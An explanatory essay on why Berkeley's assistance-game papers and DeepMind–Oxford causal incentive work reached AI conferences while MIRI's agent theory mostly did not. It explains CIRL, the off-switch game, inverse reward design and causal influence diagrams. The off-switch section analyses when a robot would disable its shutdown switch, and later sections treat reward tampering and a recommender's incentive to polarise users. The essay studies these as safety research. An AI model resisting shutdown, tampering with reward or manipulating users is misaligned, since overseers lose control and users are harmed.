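# Why assistance games and causal incentive analysis were published at AI conferences while MIRI's agent theory mostly was not

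## Three groups, one question, and where their papers appeared

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. Some researchers in the field work mathematically. They describe an idealised agent, a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and try to prove what it would do. Between 2015 and 2021, three groups developed such theories. Researchers around Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, studied assistance games, in which a robot helps a human whose goals it does not know at the start. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at Oxford drew causal diagrams to find out what an agent has reason to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, worked on agent foundations, the basic theory of how idealised agents reason and make decisions.

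The three groups all worried that a capable system with a badly chosen goal may do great damage. It may also have reason to resist correction, since a machine cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. All three groups liked to work with definitions and theorems. The Berkeley and DeepMind–Oxford papers appeared at the big AI conferences, while MIRI's work came out mostly as technical reports, preprints and forum posts.

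MIRI and the researchers behind assistance games sometimes worked on the same problem, such as how to make sure an agent can be switched off. In 2014 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, wrote *Corrigibility*, which looks for a goal that would leave an agent willing to let its operators shut it down. They presented it at a workshop of the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), took up the same problem and called its model "similar in spirit" to MIRI's. It appeared in the main programme of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2017. Why did one paper appear at a workshop and the other in the main conference proceedings?

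### The groups

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in August 2016. Its leader, Russell, is co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The centre launched with a philanthropic grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The first planned topic listed in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) is value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already set out the group's central idea that June in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presented the first formal assistance game, known by the paper's initials as CIRL. All four authors worked in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. A later paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative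 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), made it possible to solve larger games of this kind.

The Causal Incentives Working Group dates from late 2020. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, the institute's Ryan Carey and DeepMind's Tom Everitt founded the group, and other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto joined them. Here too, some of the work came before the group. Everitt and three DeepMind colleagues presented *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* at a workshop in 2019. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked whether very capable learning agents would always find ways to shortcut their own reward signal. Both papers use the causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it values.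 The group's main statement of the method is *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021).

MIRI is by far the oldest of the three groups. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took its present name in 2013. Its papers cover a wide range of topics. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) is about software that checks mathematical proofs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) is about agents that predict one another. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a new account of rational choice. In its review of 2018, MIRI presented the whole agenda as several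 approaches to one unsolved problem, which it called embedded agency. The problem is how to describe good reasoning in an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In the same review, MIRI mentions a policy of not disclosing results by default.

### Rewards, policies and computability

A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. These functions are easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

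The usual setting for problems like this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function R(s, a); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *optimal policy* is one that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

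R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the vacuum robot earns 1 for each cleaning. A robot that cleans one patch and then stops collects 1 in total, while one that alternates between cleaning and dumping forever collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. The absurd behaviour is therefore optimal, and the fault lies in the reward function rather than the optimisation.

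In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives an observation o, with probability O(o | s′, a), and keeps a belief b, a probability for each state the world might be in. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

An optimal policy now chooses actions based on beliefs about the state. This makes it much harder to compute, because even two possible states allow infinitely many beliefs. Assistance games fit this model because the robot cannot observe what the human wants.

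Causal incentive analysis also concerns optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected sum of the value nodes in the diagram. Their theorems cover diagrams with a single decision, which they consider enough to model supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and the choice of a whole policy in an MDP.

Readers need two more terms from the theory of computation to follow MIRI's work. A problem is *computable* if some program always finishes and gives the right answer, however long it takes. It is *limit-computable* if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, though no one can tell when it has settled. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly in every case. But a program can start by guessing "no", run the given program step by step,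 and change its guess to "yes" if the run ends. Its final guess is always right, but someone who has seen "no" for a year cannot know whether that guess is final. Researchers can prove theorems about an agent whose choices are only limit-computable, but an experimenter has no point at which to read off what the agent has decided.

### Kinds of publication

In computer science, conferences matter about as much as journals do in other fields. Several reviewers read each *main-track* submission and usually reject it, and the conference publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. A *workshop* is a smaller meeting attached to a conference and run by separate organisers. Workshop papers are often short or unfinished, receive lighter review, and count for much less on a CV.

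Riedel and Deibel (2020) define the remaining categories in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative" AI. They class as a manuscript any work that has not been peer reviewed but is intended for academic publication or has been posted on a preprint server. A white paper has an institution's endorsement but no outside review, which fairly describes a MIRI technical report. Web content, which includes blog and forum posts, is material that nobody intends to submit for review.

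Where a paper appears affects who reads it and whether anyone outside the author's circle has had to check it. It doesn't measure quality, since a preprint can be more accurate than a conference paper.

### Twelve papers

The table lists the year and four other facts for each of twelve papers. If a paper circulated before it appeared at a conference or in a journal, the year is when it was formally published.

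| Paper | Year | Authors' institutions | Outlet | Formalism | Algorithm or experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2016 | Berkeley | NIPS (now NeurIPS), main conference | Two-player Markov game, reducible to a POMDP | Approximate algorithm; robot navigation experiment |
| *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2017 | Berkeley; one author also at OpenAI | IJCAI (preprint 2016) | Small game with an uncertain utility | Neither; theorems and numerical plots |
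| *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2018 | Berkeley | International Conference on Machine Learning | CIRL game as a POMDP | Both; experiment in a cooking task |
| *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* | 2019 | DeepMind | IJCAI workshop on AI safety | CID | Neither |
| *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues | 2021 | DeepMind, Oxford, Toronto, Vector Institute | AAAI, technical track on philosophy and ethics of AI | CID with structural causal model | Tests on the graph; worked examples, no experiment |
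| *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, Everitt and colleagues | 2021 | DeepMind, Australian National University | *Synthese*, a philosophy journal (preprint 2019) | CID | Design principles; no experiment |
| *Corrigibility* | 2015 | MIRI, Oxford | AAAI workshop (technical report 2014) | Utility functions | Neither |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 2015 | MIRI, Cambridge | Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) | Higher-order logic | Working code in a proof checker |
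| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | 2016 | Australian National University, MIRI | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) | Bayesian agents with a special oracle | Limit-computable construction; no experiment |
| *Logical Induction* | 2016 | MIRI | Preprint; shorter version at a conference on rationality and knowledge, 2017 | Probabilities for logical sentences | Computable algorithm, far too slow to use; no experiment |
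| *Functional Decision Theory* | 2017 | MIRI | Preprint | Decision theory | Neither |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2019 | MIRI | Preprint | Mostly informal | Neither |

The last column does not line up with the outlets as neatly as one might expect. *The Off-Switch Game* and *Agent Incentives* reached main tracks without an experiment or a learning algorithm, while *Logical Induction*, which does contain an algorithm, stayed a preprint in its full form. (The algorithm would be of no practical use to anyone, which may matter more.)

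*Embedded Agency* grew out of slides and blog posts from 2018, according to MIRI's *Revisions*, a page that tracks changes to its papers. This was normal for MIRI at the time. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported results in decision theory, world-models and other areas mainly by naming posts, and called the *Embedded Agency* preprint its biggest publication of the year on agent foundations.

The groups cannot be ranked by citations because too few counts are available. The Australian National University's research portal listed 50 Scopus citations for the reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues in April 2026, but no dated count turned up for CIRL, *The Off-Switch Game*, *Agent Incentives* or *Logical Induction*. Having more counts might not help much, since Riedel and Deibel, who collected them for their own catalogue, warn that at best they measure how much people discuss a paper.

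### A difference of degree

Twelve hand-picked papers can exaggerate a contrast, so the full lists need checking too. MIRI's bibliography has 41 papers under the years 2015 to 2021. Three appeared in the main programme of a leading AI conference: *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the grain-of-truth paper at UAI in 2016, and *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* at NeurIPS in 2018. Ten more went to smaller peer-reviewed outlets or ones in neighbouring fields, including ITP, *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, though one of the ten is still listed as forthcoming. Six were workshop papers, one of which later became a book chapter. The other 22 are technical reports and preprints.

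So 13 of the 41, just under a third, had some form of peer-reviewed publication. The 41 include a few historical and forecasting studies that have nothing to do with agent foundations. The three papers at leading conferences all had first authors who worked mainly elsewhere: Jan Leike at the Australian National University, Laurent Orseau at DeepMind, and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to this list, MIRI's staff did not get a paper into the main track of one of these conferences in those years without outside co-authors, though the list doesn't show whether they tried.

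The Causal Incentives Working Group lists eight papers up to 2021. Five appeared in peer-reviewed proceedings or journals, one appeared at a workshop, and the other two were preprints whose material went into *Agent Incentives*. Five out of eight is a much higher share than MIRI's, though the numbers are very small. The group also introduces its work in a sequence of posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site where MIRI's researchers also post.

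Workshops were an ordinary place for this sort of research in 2016, and Berkeley used them too. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers from the conference that were relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main conference, including CIRL, and four were in workshops, including a poster on the off-switch game by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Russell.

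The groups also had some people in common. Ramana Kumar wrote the ITP paper with MIRI's Fallenstein and later co-wrote the reward tampering paper at DeepMind. Before Carey co-founded the causal incentives group, he wrote *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which criticizes Berkeley's approach. It is listed in MIRI's bibliography, and he presented it at an AI ethics conference. In the summer of 2018, MIRI's and CHAI's interns held a joint research workshop. These connections make it hard to attribute the whole difference in where the groups published to who could write a publishable paper.

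Riedel and Deibel found that, apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI papers from 2020 in their catalogue had already been available as preprints for several years. Their example is *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, which was available by 2017 and appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

### What might explain it

Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. The most obvious is that reviewers at AI conferences already knew MDPs, games and causal graphs, and could see what an algorithm was useful for, whereas much of MIRI's work rested on mathematical logic and produced nothing that anyone could run. The way authors described the problem may also have mattered, since a paper about learning what a user wants reads as machine learning even to someone with no interest in superintelligence.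 Institutions may have played a part too, because professors, large laboratories and their funding bring in students who need publications and colleagues who know how to get them. Perhaps MIRI did not much want to publish at these conferences, and later had a policy against publishing most of its results anywhere. Finally, and less flatteringly for the two groups that did publish, their theories may have suited a conference paper because they left out the hardest parts of the problem.

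## How assistance games work

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell and others had worked on since the late 1990s. An IRL program observes someone's actions and infers the reward function that would explain them, whereas an ordinary planning program starts with a reward function and computes what to do.

Behaviour rarely settles the matter, since many reward functions would lead to the same actions. Someone who always walks to work may enjoy walking or may just hate the bus. Many versions of IRL therefore give each candidate a probability. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, uses a version in which a person in state s chooses action a with probability

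P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ stands for a candidate reward function, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a if θ is correct. β measures how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses well. The program starts with a prior probability for each θ and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that θ, so a θ that would make those actions poor choices soon becomes unlikely.

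A robot that watches people, learns what they want and acts on that may still have the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two faults in this plan. The obvious one is that the robot may adopt the human's goal as its own. A person's behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, but the robot should not come to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell gave a fuller version of the example to Daniel Filan in an interview for a podcast on AI risk. A robot that copies someone's morning routine will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, while a useful one will make the coffee as she washes hers. The remedy is to fix the robot's goal from the start as maximising the human's reward, so that whatever it learns about that reward makes it better at doing so.

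The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and warn it about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making coffee under supervision and get it wrong. None of this fits a model in which the robot only watches and the human has no reason to help it learn.

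### The definition of the game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes both of them players in a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by the following parts:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of the next state given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one;
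- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability for each starting state and reward parameter;
- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins with a draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state according to T. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, and the human's can also depend on θ.

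CIRL is mostly an ordinary MDP with a second player. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the group wanted the smallest possible extension of an MDP, as a base case for assistance games in general. Real cases would involve many people whose goals change over time, but CIRL has only one human, whose goals (θ) never change.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because they share a reward, though the definition requires neither. If the robot is about to make tea when the human wants coffee, she stands to lose reward, so correcting the robot may be worth the moment it takes.

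### From two players to one

Games in which several players each hold private information are extremely hard to solve, even when the players share a goal. The general model is a decentralised POMDP. Each player has to track what the others believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs. General algorithms for these problems take doubly exponential time.

CIRL avoids much of this because its only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single actor.

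1. Imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see (the states and all past actions) but does not see θ.
2. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action. It gives the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. In a kitchen the rule might be "if you want soup, prepare tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, prepare bread".
3. The human knows θ, so she looks up her action in the list and takes it.
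4. The coordinator sees what she did and rules out every θ for which the list gave a different action.

The coordinator is a single agent acting under uncertainty about a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. The players don't need an actual coordinator, because its instructions depend only on information they both have, and each player can work them out and follow them. A coordinator can also imitate any pair of policies the players could choose. The best policy for the POMDP therefore gives the best pair of policies for the game.

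It follows that the robot can forget the details of the past. All it needs is the current state and its belief about θ.

The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has many options. At each step, it must choose one of |A^R| robot actions and one of |A^H|^|Θ| decision rules. In a small cooking game where each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, and the human wants one of two recipes, the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 options at each step. With six recipes, it would have more than 16,000.

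The 2018 paper on a more efficient Bellman update removed most of this computation. A Bellman update is the step in which a planning program works out the value of acting now from the value of what comes next. Because the human knows everything relevant, the program can calculate her best action for each θ directly and only has to search over the robot's actions. Hadfield-Menell reports that in a version with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one 0.11. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six in about a third of a second. These problems are still tiny, and with a third ingredient the new method took five seconds, while the standard one failed to finish in two hours.

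For a reader who knew POMDPs, the reduction turned an unfamiliar problem into one that existing algorithms could address. It also assumes a lot about people, because the coordinator's solution is the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming a human in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". A game can also have several optimal solutions in which the same human action means opposite things. If the human follows one and the robot another, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from the human's actions.

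### Why a good demonstration can be a bad lesson

In apprenticeship learning, a common way to train robots, a human first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a two-phase CIRL game and use a small example to show that the human should not always demonstrate what is best for her at the time.

The human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

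Suppose that θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly better. An expert who looks only at her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and guesses the average of that range, 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00 on her own turn, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her total is then 51, which is 4.08 more than before.

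She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's replies are still the best available once it knows she behaves this way, so neither has a reason to change. This example proves that in some games expert demonstration is not the human's best policy, even when the robot expects it. It doesn't show how common such games are.

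The cooking game shows the same thing with more human-like behaviour. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat; tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In the optimal solution that Hadfield-Menell describes, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, since only soup needs them. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing in the first round. Waiting doesn't help make the meal, but it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. This pair of policies always produced the right meal. When the human ignored the robot and the robot used ordinary IRL, they failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

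### The navigation experiment

The CIRL paper also tests teaching in a larger problem, where an exact solution would take too long. The setting is a grid on which some areas are worth more than others. In the first half of each game, the human steers the robot while it learns. In the second half, the robot starts from a random place and has to collect reward by itself.

The reward for a square was a weighted sum of its features, each measuring how close the square was to a certain point. There were three or ten features, and θ was the list of their weights, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights with a standard IRL algorithm.

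Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of steering. The expert chose the path with the highest reward. The teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect to see from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward for the path. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading picture, and η sets how much the penalty counts. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The teacher visits both of the good areas.

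Each combination was run on the same 500 random sets of weights. The thesis gives the averages, and lower is better throughout:

| Features | Human's policy | Regret | Difference in behaviour | Error in inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teacher | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teacher | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Regret is the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. The next column gives the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the behaviour implied by the inferred weights departs from that implied by the true ones. Teaching cut regret by 98% with three features and by 73% with ten. The advantage was statistically significant on every measure (F > 962, p < 0.0001).

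With ten features, though, the robot behaved much better while the error in the inferred rewards hardly fell, presumably because quite different weights can lead to similar paths. That is fine as long as the robot stays on this grid, but it might matter more if someone moved the robot to a new one.

A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human teacher to be. The teacher did best when the robot expected her to be good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching her, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many goals for which her path would be optimal.

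Both "humans" in the experiment were programs, and the teacher used a formula based on how the robot learned. The results show how much good teaching can help, but they don't show that people teach this way.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, while the robot being off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

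Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human is rational, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring beats the next best option by 4. The whole gain comes from the 40% of cases in which she prevents a loss of 10.

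In general, let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the expected value according to the robot's beliefs. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad. The proof is close to a familiar result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational agent worse off. Her decision tells the robot whether U is positive, and waiting for it costs nothing in this model.

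The incentive can be very small. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 by deferring. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing and is indifferent between deferring and acting.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, MIRI's *Corrigibility* had also achieved indifference at best. *Corrigibility* added terms to a utility function that the agent already had, whereas the robot in the off-switch game does not know the utility function and treats the human's decision as evidence about it. Without that evidence, the robot would have no incentive to wait for the human. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

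People make mistakes, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone: it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Suppose that the human in the numerical example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

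This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The threshold is 0.4 because that is the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it became 95% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time.

The original paper uses a subtler model of error, in which the human is most likely to slip when little is at stake. It also assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive then becomes

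Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

where π′(U) measures how quickly her willingness to approve rises with the value of the action, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but for no reason.

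In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that neither of these assumptions is very natural. They allow any belief and any pattern of error by treating a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Deferring is then worth the expected gain from the good actions she allows, minus the expected loss from the bad actions she allows. This separates two kinds of mistake that the single number e combines, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones. In the example, a nervous supervisor who stops every bad action and half of the good ones still makes deferring worth 3, which is more than acting is worth.

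Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain a robot should be about what people want, using simulated customers who gave it a rough indication of their preferences. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. With more uncertainty, it had a stronger incentive to wait but made too little use of what the customers had told it, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

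They also note that the model covers a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. Later objections to the result build on limitations like these.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, NIPS 2017) extended this reasoning to reward functions that people write down. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it. Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she meant. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward function the better it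 produces the behaviour she wants *in the environments she had in mind*. Those contained no lava, so a true goal that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot considers both possible, plans for the worse one and avoids the lava. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally, even when nobody had given it a lava detector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

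Follow-up work made the method easier to use. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) no longer required the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let designers write a separate reward function for each environment and treated each one as further evidence about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell describes a test of this approach in which 30 people recruited online set rewards for a grid world by moving sliders. Working on one environment at a time took them less time and gave better results in new environments than looking for one function to fit all five. They rated it 5.5 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 2.4 for the single function.

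All these methods need a program that can track many possible goals and how likely each one is. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the inference methods of the time could not do this for any system advanced enough to be dangerous. He thought assistance games could improve near-term products and show researchers what to work on, but that building a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk.

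## How causal incentive analysis works

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s as a compact way to represent decisions. Suppose a tourist must decide tonight whether to visit the beach or a museum tomorrow. Her diagram has four nodes: the weather, the forecast, her choice and her enjoyment. An arrow from the weather to the forecast means that the forecast depends on the weather, and one from the forecast to her choice means that she reads the forecast before choosing. Arrows also run from the weather and her choice to her enjoyment, which depends on both.

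Suppose sun and rain are equally likely. The beach is worth 10 to her in the sun and nothing in the rain, and the museum is worth 6 in any weather. With no forecast, she goes to the museum and gets 6. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, she goes to the beach when it predicts sun, for an expected 8 (0.8 × 10), and to the museum when it predicts rain, for 6. Her expected enjoyment is then 7. If she could see tomorrow's weather, she would expect 8 and have no use for the forecast.

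Analysts drew such diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system trained to maximise a given objective will behave.

### Reading the arrows as causes

In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow between two uncertain quantities may mean only that one carries information about the other. An analyst could reverse the arrow between the weather and the forecast, adjust the probabilities, and give the tourist the same advice. But the reversed diagram would wrongly imply that bribing the forecaster could change the weather, when it would change the tourist's plans and not the weather. Predicting the effects of such interference correctly requires arrows that run from cause to effect, as they do in a causal influence diagram (CID).

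A CID has nodes of three types:

- *chance nodes*, the features of the world that the agent does not choose directly;
- *decision nodes*, which the agent does choose;
- *utility nodes*, whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise.

An arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, which means the agent observes that variable before deciding. A *directed path* follows the arrows forwards from one node to another, as in weather → forecast → choice. No directed path may lead back to its starting point.

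The graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds a function for every node except the decision. Each function gives the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy. Researchers can then work out the effect of an intervention, written do(X = x), by replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving the others unchanged.

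### Four questions about a recommender system

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show someone. Its designers want it to suit her interests so that she clicks. They do not want it to feed her polarising posts because polarised people click more predictably. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of original opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
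- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. The system chooses posts using only its model of the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues define four properties a variable in such a diagram can have, and give a graphical test for each.

| Property | X has it if | Test on the graph | Nodes that pass here |
|---|---|---|---|
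| Value of information | the agent could do better by observing X before deciding | after adding a link from X to the decision, X still tells the agent something about its utility that its other observations do not | original opinions; the model of them |
| Response incentive | under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | a directed path from X to the decision, after deleting useless information links | original opinions; the model of them |
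| Value of control | the agent could do better by setting X itself | a directed path from X to utility, after the same deletions | everything except the posts |
| Instrumental control incentive | the agent can change its utility by way of its influence on X | a directed path from the decision through X to utility | influenced opinions; clicks |

The test for value of information uses *d-separation*, a standard rule for reading a graph. A path normally stops carrying information once the agent knows a variable along it, which is why the forecast is useless to someone who has seen the weather. Where two arrows on the path meet at a variable, the rule is reversed, and the path carries information only if the agent knows about that variable. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet the lawn, and learning that the sprinkler was off is evidence about the rain only for someone who knows whether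 the lawn is wet. An information link is useless, and can be deleted, if the observation is d-separated from every utility node that the decision can affect.

An agent can have a response incentive on a variable it does not see. The tourist never sees tomorrow's weather, but a change in the weather would change the forecast and therefore her plans. Designers sometimes want such an incentive, for example on a shutdown button.

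Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour, since the recommender would gain from setting the user's *original* opinions, which it has no means of changing. An early version of the work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), argued that incentives ought to predict what an agent does and should therefore apply only to variables it can influence. The instrumental control incentive adds that requirement. Formally, X has one if, for every optimal policy,

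E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had made some decision d, and U(X_d) is the utility when X has that value and the agent's actual decision stays the same.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that the system can show a political post, which makes the user angry, or an apolitical one, which leaves her calm. She clicks with these probabilities:

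| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical post | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The political post has a 0.6 chance of a click and the apolitical one 0.4, so the optimal policy is to show the political post. If the user saw that post but had the opinions she would have had after the apolitical one, she would be calm and the chance of a click would fall to 0.3. Half of the expected clicks therefore come from making her angry, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

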